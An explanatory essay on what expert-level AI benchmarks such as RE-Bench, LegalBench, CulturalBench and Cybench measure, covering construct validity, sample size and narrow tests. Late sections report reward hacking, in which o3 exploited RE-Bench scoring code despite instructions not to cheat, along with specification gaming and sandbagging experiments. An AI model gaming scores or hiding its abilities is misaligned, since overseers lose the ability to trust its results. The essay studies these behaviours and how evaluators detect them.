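# What expert-level AI benchmarks measure and what they miss: RE-Bench, LegalBench, CulturalBench and Cybench

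## What a benchmark is and what makes it valid

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems on some ability. The tasks in an expert-level benchmark require skill or knowledge that takes people years to acquire. Four examples are RE-Bench (machine-learning research engineering), LegalBench (legal reasoning), CulturalBench (knowledge of particular cultures) and Cybench (offensive cybersecurity). Each samples a small part of a large field, but people often treat the score as a measure of the whole field. Whether that interpretation is valid depends on what the score is evidence of. Psychologists developed a vocabulary for this question in the 1950s, when they needed to evaluate tests of personality and other traits that can't be observed directly, and AI researchers have borrowed most of it.

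The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes the original bench mark as a groove that supported a levelling rod, from which surveyors measured other heights. A second surveyor can check a height directly, but legal reasoning is a construct, an ability that testers cannot observe directly and have to infer from how a person or a machine does on particular tasks.

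### A task and a metric that stand for a construct

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a construct (“phenomenon” in the paper). Its example is GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to word problems. The metric is exact match, which means a program gives credit only if the final answer is the same as the one in the answer key.

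*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems written by people, with 1,000 kept for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one of the three samples printed in the paper, Tina buys three twelve-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Three of them drink three cans each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. The solver has to work out how many cans are left.

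The answer is 36 − (9 + 8 + 5) = 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the cans drunk and arrives at 11, so a program using that solution as its key would mark the right answer wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them, so this kind of error does not invalidate the benchmark. But it shows that a metric can fail to match its construct even in one of the simplest cases. Exact match can also give too much credit, because Cobbe and colleagues note that models sometimes reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning.

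GSM8K scores also depend on abilities other than the one the benchmark is said to measure, because a model has to both understand the story in each problem and do the arithmetic. The models of 2021 made so many arithmetic errors that Cobbe and colleagues gave them a calculator, so that these errors wouldn't hide good reasoning. Bean and colleagues would prefer to make such help part of the benchmark, because laboratories with different set-ups otherwise get scores that can't be compared. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, and are uneasy only when readers treat scores on math problems as a measure of logical reasoning.

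That stretch is easy to make because the label is vague. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that educators disagree about what mathematical reasoning is. MATH, a set of harder problems, was based on the idea of "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath on contributions to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers usually go straight from the broad idea to the test, and want benchmark builders to first define explicitly which observable behaviour will count and why. For GSM8K, the definition might be "finds the right total from a short story in at most eight steps of arithmetic". That claim is modest, and outsiders such as teachers can argue about it without reading any code.

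### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the construct. Several kinds of evidence bear on it, and a driving test can illustrate them.

| Kind of validity | What it means | In a driving test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a sensible measure of the construct | Candidates drive a car; a spelling test would convince nobody |
| Content | The tasks cover the important parts of the construct | The route has junctions, roundabouts and parking as well as straight road |
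| Ecological | The tasks resemble the setting in which people will use the ability | Candidates drive in ordinary traffic, outside a simulator |
| Predictive | Scores forecast performance outside the test | Candidates who make few faults have fewer accidents in later years |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same construct | The examiner's verdict matches that of an instructor who knows the candidate |
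| Discriminant | Scores do not simply track some different construct | Fast readers do no better at the wheel than slow readers |

Strictly speaking, validity is a property of a claim based on a score, so the same test can support one claim but not another. A licence earned in a small car is good evidence that its holder can drive to the shops, but poor evidence that they can drive an articulated lorry. Wallach and colleagues therefore conclude that testers must re-examine validity whenever they use a test for a new purpose. They also count the effects of testing as part of validity. For example, if instructors drill pupils on the examiner's usual routes, the test has changed what pupils learn, and a pass no longer means quite the same thing.

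Benchmarks can leave very large gaps in what they cover. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Of the coverage relevant to the law, 61.6% concerned the tendency of models to make things up and 31.2% the reliability of their performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The last of these gaps does not extend to every public benchmark, since RE-Bench, whose tasks are projects rather than questions, tests work close to autonomous AI development.

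Convergent and discriminant validity are easier to check numerically because the checks need only scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, ranked the models on each one and correlated the rankings. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Desai and colleagues then compared how well one shared ability and two separate abilities predicted the models' answers to individual questions on a pair of benchmarks. For a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, the second ability improved prediction by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two reasoning benchmarks the gain was 0.016, so by this measure reasoning benchmarks differed slightly more from one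 another than from knowledge benchmarks.

One of their cases shows how a test can be mislabeled. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. A model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not give enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were in fact closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

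This is a good reason to distrust benchmark labels, but it does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in language models. Desai and colleagues did not correct for a general ability that might raise every score, and they excluded tasks that take more than one exchange, which rules out tests like RE-Bench and Cybench.

### How benchmark builders handle validity

In November 2025 Bean and colleagues published a systematic review of whether benchmark builders attend to validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept 445 and answered a long list of questions about each. The model's screening seems tolerably accurate, since in a check on 50 articles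 it kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review and let through two that did not.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a stated, widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain request. Only 16.0% of the articles reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so for most of these benchmarks a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Bean and colleagues were fairly generous about what counted as evidence, accepting an argument that the design captured what users want.

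How far to trust these percentages is another matter. Reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers twice, and across 30 questions their agreement came to a mean kappa of .524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. Kappa corrects for luck. In the version they use,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P$ is the share of papers on which two reviewers agree and $k$ is the number of possible answers. Perfect agreement gives 1, and picking answers blindly gives about 0.

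Agreement varied widely around the average. It was nearly perfect on whether a benchmark was publicly available (.939) and very poor on several of the questions behind the headline figures. Two reviewers agreed on whether the paper defined its construct only 53.7% of the time (kappa .073). If each had said "yes" to a random 78% of papers, they would have agreed about 66% of the time. Kappa was .146 for how closely the task resembled real use, .305 for evidence of validity and .317 for whether the definition was contested. Bean and colleagues give no agreement figure for the use of statistics, though it should be easier to agree on whether a paper prints an error bar than on whether a definition is contested. The figures on definitions and realism are best read as rough impressions by informed readers.

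The review recorded whether authors made a case for their test, but a test can be sound without a written defence or poor despite a fluent one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the review that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Where that evidence is missing, readers have to judge the value of a score from the tasks and the scoring rule.

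### Why researchers built expert-level tests

GSM8K's school problems were hard for models when the benchmark appeared. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that simply training a larger model on their data would take $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had. Models have since passed 80%, though nobody has built one that large. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that individual benchmarks now saturate faster and faster, meaning that top scores come so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. Once school problems could no longer rank the strongest systems, harder problems were needed, and professional work was an obvious source.

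Developers and governments also wanted warning of specific abilities. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers of the most advanced models have committed to choosing safeguards based on their models' measured abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests for abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons and to automating AI research. According to Eriksson and colleagues, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under European law. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) notes that a 2023 US executive order called for benchmarks of AI's cybersecurity risks. The next administration revoked that order.

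A developer has to rely on other evidence when its tests saturate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines how Anthropic judged whether an earlier model, Opus 4.6, could automate research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The four benchmarks differ a good deal in form. RE-Bench, from the research organisation METR, consists of seven machine-learning engineering tasks like those a researcher at an AI company might face. Each task is rated at eight hours, and evaluators compare a model's result with human experts' results on the same task.

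*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) sorts 162 tasks from 36 sources into six types of legal reasoning, including spotting the issue in a set of facts and interpreting a text. Legal professionals contributed tasks that they thought were either useful in practice or interesting tests of legal skill.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,696 questions about daily life, etiquette and society in 45 countries and regions. Five people from the relevant country or region checked each question, and it stayed in only if at least four of them agreed on an answer.

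Cybench contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks that Zhang and colleagues took from four competitions. Each task is a security puzzle that a player solves by recovering a hidden string. The model can run commands in a Linux environment, and it scores 1 for the correct string and 0 for anything else.

The benchmarks' builders wanted harder tests, but they also questioned the validity of existing ones. Guha and colleagues objected that earlier legal testing relied on professional exams such as the Uniform Bar Exam, which do not always represent what lawyers would use a model for. As the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put it, in a line quoted by Eriksson and colleagues, "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". Chiu and colleagues found that older cultural tests relied too heavily on Wikipedia and similar web sources, which models see in training,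 or on international surveys that cover few cultural concepts. Zhang and colleagues wanted openly available security tasks at a professional level, since earlier open collections had gone no further than school and university competitions.

But making a test harder can make it less representative. Kwa and colleagues warn that benchmark builders often select items on which current models do badly compared with people, which biases comparisons between the two. CulturalBench may have this problem, because its question-writers tried their drafts on an AI system and had help revising them to be harder. Questions chosen partly because a 2024 model did badly on them are not a fair sample of knowledge about a culture, and a low score on them may make the model seem to know less than it did.

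## Narrow tests and broad claims

A benchmark can be narrow in three ways. It may cover only a small part of its field, like a contracts exam used to test general legal knowledge. Its tasks may be short and self-contained, while the work they represent takes weeks and depends on other people. Or it may have so few items that luck strongly affects the score. These problems need different remedies. For example, adding a thousand contracts questions would make the exam's scores more precise, but it would still test only contracts.

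LegalBench and RE-Bench are narrow in almost opposite ways. LegalBench, by Guha and colleagues, covers many areas of law, but each question is very small. Claude Fable 5, the top model on an October 2026 leaderboard for the benchmark, used about nine seconds and about 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, though each can fill a working day.

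Legal tests have short questions mainly because long answers are expensive to grade. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical test made of everyday questions, such as whether an employer can fire someone for telling a coworker their salary. Two good answers may share few words, so a program can't grade them by comparing them with a key, and a lawyer who could grade them may charge more than $1,000 an hour. Most builders of legal tests therefore settle for multiple choice or classification. On a multiple-choice question, a model can earn full credit by picking the right letter, without having to state the legal principle and apply it to the facts as a lawyer would.

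Harder questions do not make a test broader. Chess takes people many years to master, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts that chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to focus on deep searches through possible moves, at the expense of other problems. These methods made computers much better at chess but did not make chess a broader test.

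### The bar exam as evidence of competence

To get from a high score to a broad ability, a reader has to accept four premises:

1. The items on the test represent the work of the field.
2. The score tracks success on those items.
3. In people, whatever produces a high score also produces competence in the field.
4. The same is true of models.

The bar exam, which most US law graduates must pass before they can practise, is a good example because researchers have studied it as a test of both people and models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, the version most states use. That beat even Arizona's high pass mark of 273, according to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

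The exam represents only part of legal work. The law professor Deborah Jones Merritt, in *Building a Better Bar*, divides minimum competence into twelve components. A written exam can test some of them, such as identifying legal issues and interpreting legal materials, but can hardly test dealing with clients, managing a workload or coping with stress. Merritt would also drop multiple-choice questions, which bear little resemblance to how lawyers think, and keep written exercises modelled on a new lawyer's tasks.

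Bar examiners have begun to test more of the work lawyers do. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE, 2026) announced a replacement for the exam GPT-4 took, due in ten jurisdictions from July 2026. The new exam covers seven skills, including client counselling and negotiation, which the NCBE chose after a nationwide survey of what new lawyers do. Nevada is going further, with a licensing process in which candidates work with clients under supervision. The state's supreme court has approved it, according to *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025).

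The premise that the score tracks success on the items is better supported, though a combined score can hide uneven performance. Reports put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on the bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez showed that this figure came from a comparison with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Against a July group, Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on essays. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th overall and the 15th on essays. GPT-4 still passed, but multiple choice makes up half of the total, so a strong result there made up for middling essays, even though writing is closer to lawyers' daily work.

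Newer models do well on the multiple-choice part. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that three general-purpose models missed between 13 and 23 of 200 such questions, so they got about 88% to 94% right. These figures are unlikely to be too high, because Descrybe sells a competing legal product and had no reason to flatter the models.

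Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, describes a study of whether new lawyers with higher exam scores were also better at their work. It compared the scores of more than 500 lawyers with ratings from supervisors, peers, judges and the lawyers themselves. It found a "negligible, although positive" relationship between multiple-choice scores and ratings. Lawyers whose total score was one standard deviation higher had ratings between 0% and 4% higher, depending on who rated them.

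This is weaker evidence against the exam than it looks. Only people who eventually passed could be rated as lawyers, and leaving out everyone else shrinks the correlation. Height predicts little among professional basketball players for the same reason. The lawyers also chose their own raters. The study is decent evidence that bar scores don't rank licensed lawyers well, but it can't show what would happen if Nevada licensed people who fail.

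The exam also doesn't have to test every skill a lawyer needs, because candidates usually have some of them already. Nearly everyone who sits it has spent three years at law school, and most have worked in a law office. They can follow a matter for months, notice that a client is leaving something out, and ask a colleague when they are stuck.

### What a model may lack

The premise that the same holds for models is the weakest of the four, because a model can have the tested skill without the skills that accompany it in a person. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection to GPT-4's exam results in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They argued that bar exams overemphasize subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and that any two exam questions are more like each other than like the tasks professionals do.

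Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn the objection into a formal condition. They represent an understanding of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and write $f^*$ for the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. If $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of understandings that people have, a good exam is a set of questions $S$ for which

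$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

The guarantee covers only members of $\mathcal{F}_h$. It applies to models if they can understand the concept only in ways that people can. If models misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, a model can answer all of $S$ correctly and still misunderstand it.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and about as often to edit one correctly. When sorting examples into valid and invalid, the models were wrong on a little over a quarter of them. The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because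 it is scaled so that blind guessing gives 1. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

The contrast with people is probably too sharp, since many economics students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then misapply it. The failure rates also come from models that are now old. But the condition does not depend on those rates, because an exam designed around human mistakes can miss mistakes that only models make.

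Bar examiners, for example, have little reason to test whether a candidate would make up a court case, since someone who knows enough law to pass would rarely do so by accident. Language models did it often enough to cause trouble in court. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has logged 2,334 cases with invented material. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 decisions of this kind involve licensed lawyers, so a professional licence does not guarantee that its holder checks citations.

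This gap seems to be closing. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Overall, he does not consider invented citations a major problem. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Hicks describes a test in which briefs by even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Lawyers make these mistakes too, and without their error rate on the same briefs, we can't tell whether the models are worse. But a score of 90% on a multiple-choice test does little to rule out such mistakes.

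### Critics and defenders of general benchmarks

Raji and colleagues object to treating benchmarks as measures of a general ability. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world. The monster Grover finds rooms for carrots and for tall things, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and is back outside.

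A test does not need to include everything it is meant to measure, so the comparison with a museum is weaker than it seems. A pollster can learn how a country will vote from a thousand people if the sample is fair. The stronger part of the argument is that the tasks in these benchmarks are not a fair sample of anything. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". Many of the 30 initial proposals for GLUE, which came from an informal survey of colleagues, were discarded for practical reasons such as licences and awkward formats. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India.

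The labels then encouraged much broader claims than the tasks could support. SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, has eight tasks, all in English. In 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE and called this an important milestone toward general AI.

The best case for narrow tests comes from the history that Raji and colleagues themselves recount. In the 1980s IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted a common method for research on speech recognition and machine translation, with public training data, a shared task and a neutral referee to score entries. Researchers who had reported results about twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. Face recognition went through a similar change after 1993. Until then few groups had tested their programs on the same pictures, so nobody could tell which was better.

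Benchmarks still need to be cheap to run because, as Eriksson and colleagues note, developers may run them many times while training a model. A fixed answer key also makes scoring consistent no matter who runs the test, which a panel of lawyers reading briefs will not do. Defenders can add that some good narrow tests, such as the early speech-recognition tests, were never presented as anything broader. But the GLUE paper presented its benchmark as an evaluation of general-purpose language understanding, and LegalBench's short questions test less than the term "legal reasoning" suggests.

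Raji and colleagues want more benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. Their dispute with benchmark makers is mostly about how the tests are labelled, and they are right about that. But they are too pessimistic about fixing general benchmarks. They argue that adding more tasks would not help, yet it can help if someone first lists the work of the field and then chooses tasks to match, as the bar examiners tried to do with their survey of new lawyers.

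### How much 40 tasks can show

Even a fair sample may be too small. Suppose a model solves 36 of 40 independent tasks, a score of 90%. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of the score, roughly its typical distance from the model's success rate on the whole pool, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{40}} \approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 percentage points. A 95% interval by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 77% to 96%. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so getting it down to one point would take 900 tasks.

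If the model solves all 40 tasks, the formula gives an error of zero, which can't be right. It is better to find the highest true failure rate $q$ at which a perfect score would not be very surprising. The chance of solving all 40 is $(1-q)^{40}$, which stays above 5% as long as $q$ is below 7.2%. A common shortcut for this limit, three divided by the number of tasks, gives 7.5%. A perfect score on 40 tasks is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 14.

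Whether that is good enough depends on the job. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who said that 80% accuracy may be fine for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99%. By the same shortcut, a system would have to complete 300 tasks without failure to put its failure rate below 1%.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. CUAD, a benchmark for reading contracts, has 13,000 expert annotations from only 500 contracts, and a model that misreads one contract may get several of its clauses wrong. Suppose 40 tasks come in four groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the score then grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$. The 40 tasks give about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the standard error for a score of 90% rises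 from 4.7 to about 6.5 points. Running the model again on the same tasks averages out the randomness in its answers, but gives no information about other tasks in the pool.

Adding tasks in expert fields is expensive. Guha and colleagues report that CUAD would have cost over $2 million, or more than $150 per annotation, without its volunteers. LegalBench uses small sets of questions to cover many different tasks, which makes its measurement of each task less precise.

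All of these figures apply only to tasks like those in the sample. If a model answers 40 out of 40 bar questions correctly, the 7.5% bound applies to similar bar questions. It doesn't measure how often the model would mishandle a negotiation, and neither would testing the model on more bar questions.

### What a low score rules out

Developers and governments also take a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This inference holds only if the ability requires the tested skill and the testers drew out the model's best performance.

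A narrow test can be enough to rule out a kind of harm if every route to that harm requires the skill being tested. For example, a model that cannot write working code cannot write new malware on its own. But few skills are necessary for every route. An intruder may get into a company's network through a newly discovered software flaw or with a convincing email, so a model that fails at finding flaws may still be able to write a convincing email. A person working with the model can also supply the skill it lacks.

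A low score on a very hard test is poor evidence that a model is safe, because causing harm may take much less skill than passing the test. Failure on an easy test of a skill the harm requires is much stronger evidence of safety. But as models improve, they stop failing easy tests, and developers lose this stronger evidence.

Testers may also underestimate a model by giving it too little time, poor tools or a single attempt, while a determined user would keep trying. Eriksson and colleagues also discuss "sandbagging", in which a developer deliberately understates a model's abilities, perhaps to avoid regulation. In an experiment they cite, Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. Normal scores on general tests therefore don't prove that a model's scores on dangerous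 abilities reflect what it can do, though the experiment doesn't show that models would hide abilities without being told to.

The sampling arithmetic also applies to failures. A model that fails all 40 tasks in a hacking test could still have a true success rate of about 7% on such tasks. At that rate, an attacker who used it on twenty similar, independent targets would have a 78% chance of breaking into at least one.

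## Research engineering: RE-Bench and the limits of a clear objective

Research engineers at AI companies turn machine learning ideas into working code, and spend much of their time making that code faster or the resulting models more accurate. RE-Bench tests this second part of the job. Each of its seven tasks gives an agent (a model plus its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and keep notes) a working program to improve by a stated measure. Kwa and colleagues, who reused the tasks to study the length of jobs AI can complete, list them all.

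| Task | What the agent has to do | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing its behaviour | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast graphics-chip program that computes running totals | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with scrambled word representations | Loss (prediction error) on web text |
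| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best set-up for a training run, using only runs less than a fiftieth as large | Loss of the chosen set-up, plus the error in predicting that loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation | Loss on web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a good chatbot | Share of comparisons won, with another model as judge |
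| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

These tasks are open-ended, meaning they have many possible solutions of different quality. For example, an engineer can speed up a training script in dozens of ways. But the goal is fixed, and the agent can measure its progress toward it. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), agents have one command that computes their current score and another that lists their earlier scores. An agent can therefore make a change, check the new score, keep or discard the change, and try again.

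### Putting seconds and losses on one scale

The raw results come in different units, so METR rescales them. The starting program gets 0, and a reference solution, on which an expert spent much longer than eight hours, gets 1. The simplest formula that does this is

$$\text{score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{start}}},$$

where $s$ is the raw result of the agent's program, and $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are those of the starting program and the reference solution. On the two speed tasks, the raw result is the logarithm of the running time. Suppose a script takes 100 seconds at the start and the reference solution takes 25. An agent that gets it down to 50 seconds scores 0.5, because it has achieved one of the two halvings that separate the start from the reference. An agent that beats 25 seconds scores more than 1.

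METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people with professional experience in machine learning. It recruited them from its staff's contacts, applicants for its research jobs and graduate students. Their average score was 0.64, equivalent to about 41 seconds for the imaginary script. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

To compare people and agents over longer periods, METR combined separate attempts. It simulated 16 hours of human work by taking the better of two experts' eight-hour results, and 32 hours by taking the best of four. It gave DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, an eight-hour budget by running it 16 times for half an hour each and keeping the best result. With that budget, it did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. More time helped, but DeepSeek-V3 needed 16 hours to match OpenAI's o1 after one hour.

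So nobody in the 32-hour comparison worked on a problem for 32 hours. Four people who each work for a day all start from the beginning, so none of them can spend a second day applying what they learned from the first day's mistakes. METR acknowledges that its method might not show how well people would do with more time. The experts also had to balance two aims, because METR wanted a good score after two hours and the best possible score after eight.

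### From almost no successes to almost no failures

Kwa and colleagues turned the scores into passes and failures. An agent passes a task if it reaches the average score of experts who worked on it for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published logs, gives the success rates of 36 models under a pass-or-fail rule and shows that models have improved greatly.

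| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | October 2024 | 9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% |

The pass mark is demanding, since an average expert would miss it about half the time. DeepSeek-V3 scores 0% on this list, even though METR's other method had put it ahead of almost a quarter of the experts. Opus 4.6, at the top with 97%, nearly always matched the average expert, but the score doesn't measure by how much it exceeded them.

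Small differences between models mean little, because a model that becomes reliable at one more of the seven tasks gains about 14 points. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, scores 25%, behind the older GPT-5. The ranking can also change with the choice of tasks and scoring rule. In an earlier METR evaluation, discussed in the LessWrong post *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, o3 did worse than other models on five RE-Bench tasks but very well on a much larger set of software tasks. A commenter on the post advised against drawing strong conclusions from five tasks. That was good advice, because o3 is ahead of every model released before it on the Stanford list.

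RE-Bench no longer distinguishes between the best models, and some similar tests have the same problem. According to *Section 2* of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model beat the best human result on every task in the company's own research-engineering suite. It sped up the training of a language model 52-fold on average, compared with 34-fold for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The tasks must therefore leave out something important about those jobs.

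Such a test is harder when models start from the best known solution. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models from 2026 tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy in less time. The record was 1.98 seconds on a single chip. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the testers gave them an older solution that took 2.59 seconds. According to the title, Claude Fable 5 performed best at both the speedrun and specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

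### Raising the score without doing the work

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that some agents got impossibly high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring code or task set-up instead of solving the problem. This happened in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, METR's broader collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually happened in every run.

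METR suggests that RE-Bench's scoring function was easier to get around mainly because agents could read all of it. The harder tasks or the different scaffolds may also have contributed. If METR is right, access to the scoring function helps agents find shortcuts as well as measure their progress.

Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of this. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions did match. Telling o3 to solve a task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. The human experts had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar. However, the experts also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

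A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of ability until someone has checked how the agent got it. METR tries to remove successful exploits from its reported results, but says it may miss some. It looks for abnormally high scores and has a model read the transcripts, and people then review the runs flagged by either method. On a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods found the same two exploits, the model reader found two more, and the score check found one more.

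Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many animals they have failed to count. If the two methods work independently, the estimated total is $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$, one more than METR found. The real number could well be higher, because both methods are more likely to detect blatant exploits than subtle ones. With counts this small, the estimate is only a rough check, but it supports METR's view that it may be undercounting.

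A more reliable remedy is to keep the agent away from the scoring. *RLE-Bench* (2026), a set of 51 robot-learning tasks, has separate environments for development and evaluation. The agent works in the development environment, within time and compute limits, and submits a finished product in a prescribed format. A verifier then tests the product in the evaluation environment, which the agent does not control.

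This makes tampering much harder but doesn't guarantee that the score measures the right thing. In RE-Bench's chatbot task, the judge is Llama-3 8B, a small language model. An agent could discover which style of answer Llama-3 picks more often and use it to win more comparisons without making the chatbot more useful or touching the scoring code.

### Work without a clear score

Most research doesn't come with a score. Before an engineer spends a day speeding up a training script, someone has to decide that the work is worth a day. In RE-Bench, METR has already made that decision, so an agent's score doesn't measure whether it would notice that the script is about to become obsolete.

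Kwa and colleagues describe other ways in which RE-Bench and their other tasks differ from real work. A program must be able to score every solution, which restricts the form of the solution and reduces the need for value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake heavily. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. RE-Bench is more realistic than many tests in requiring agents to use limited computing power efficiently.

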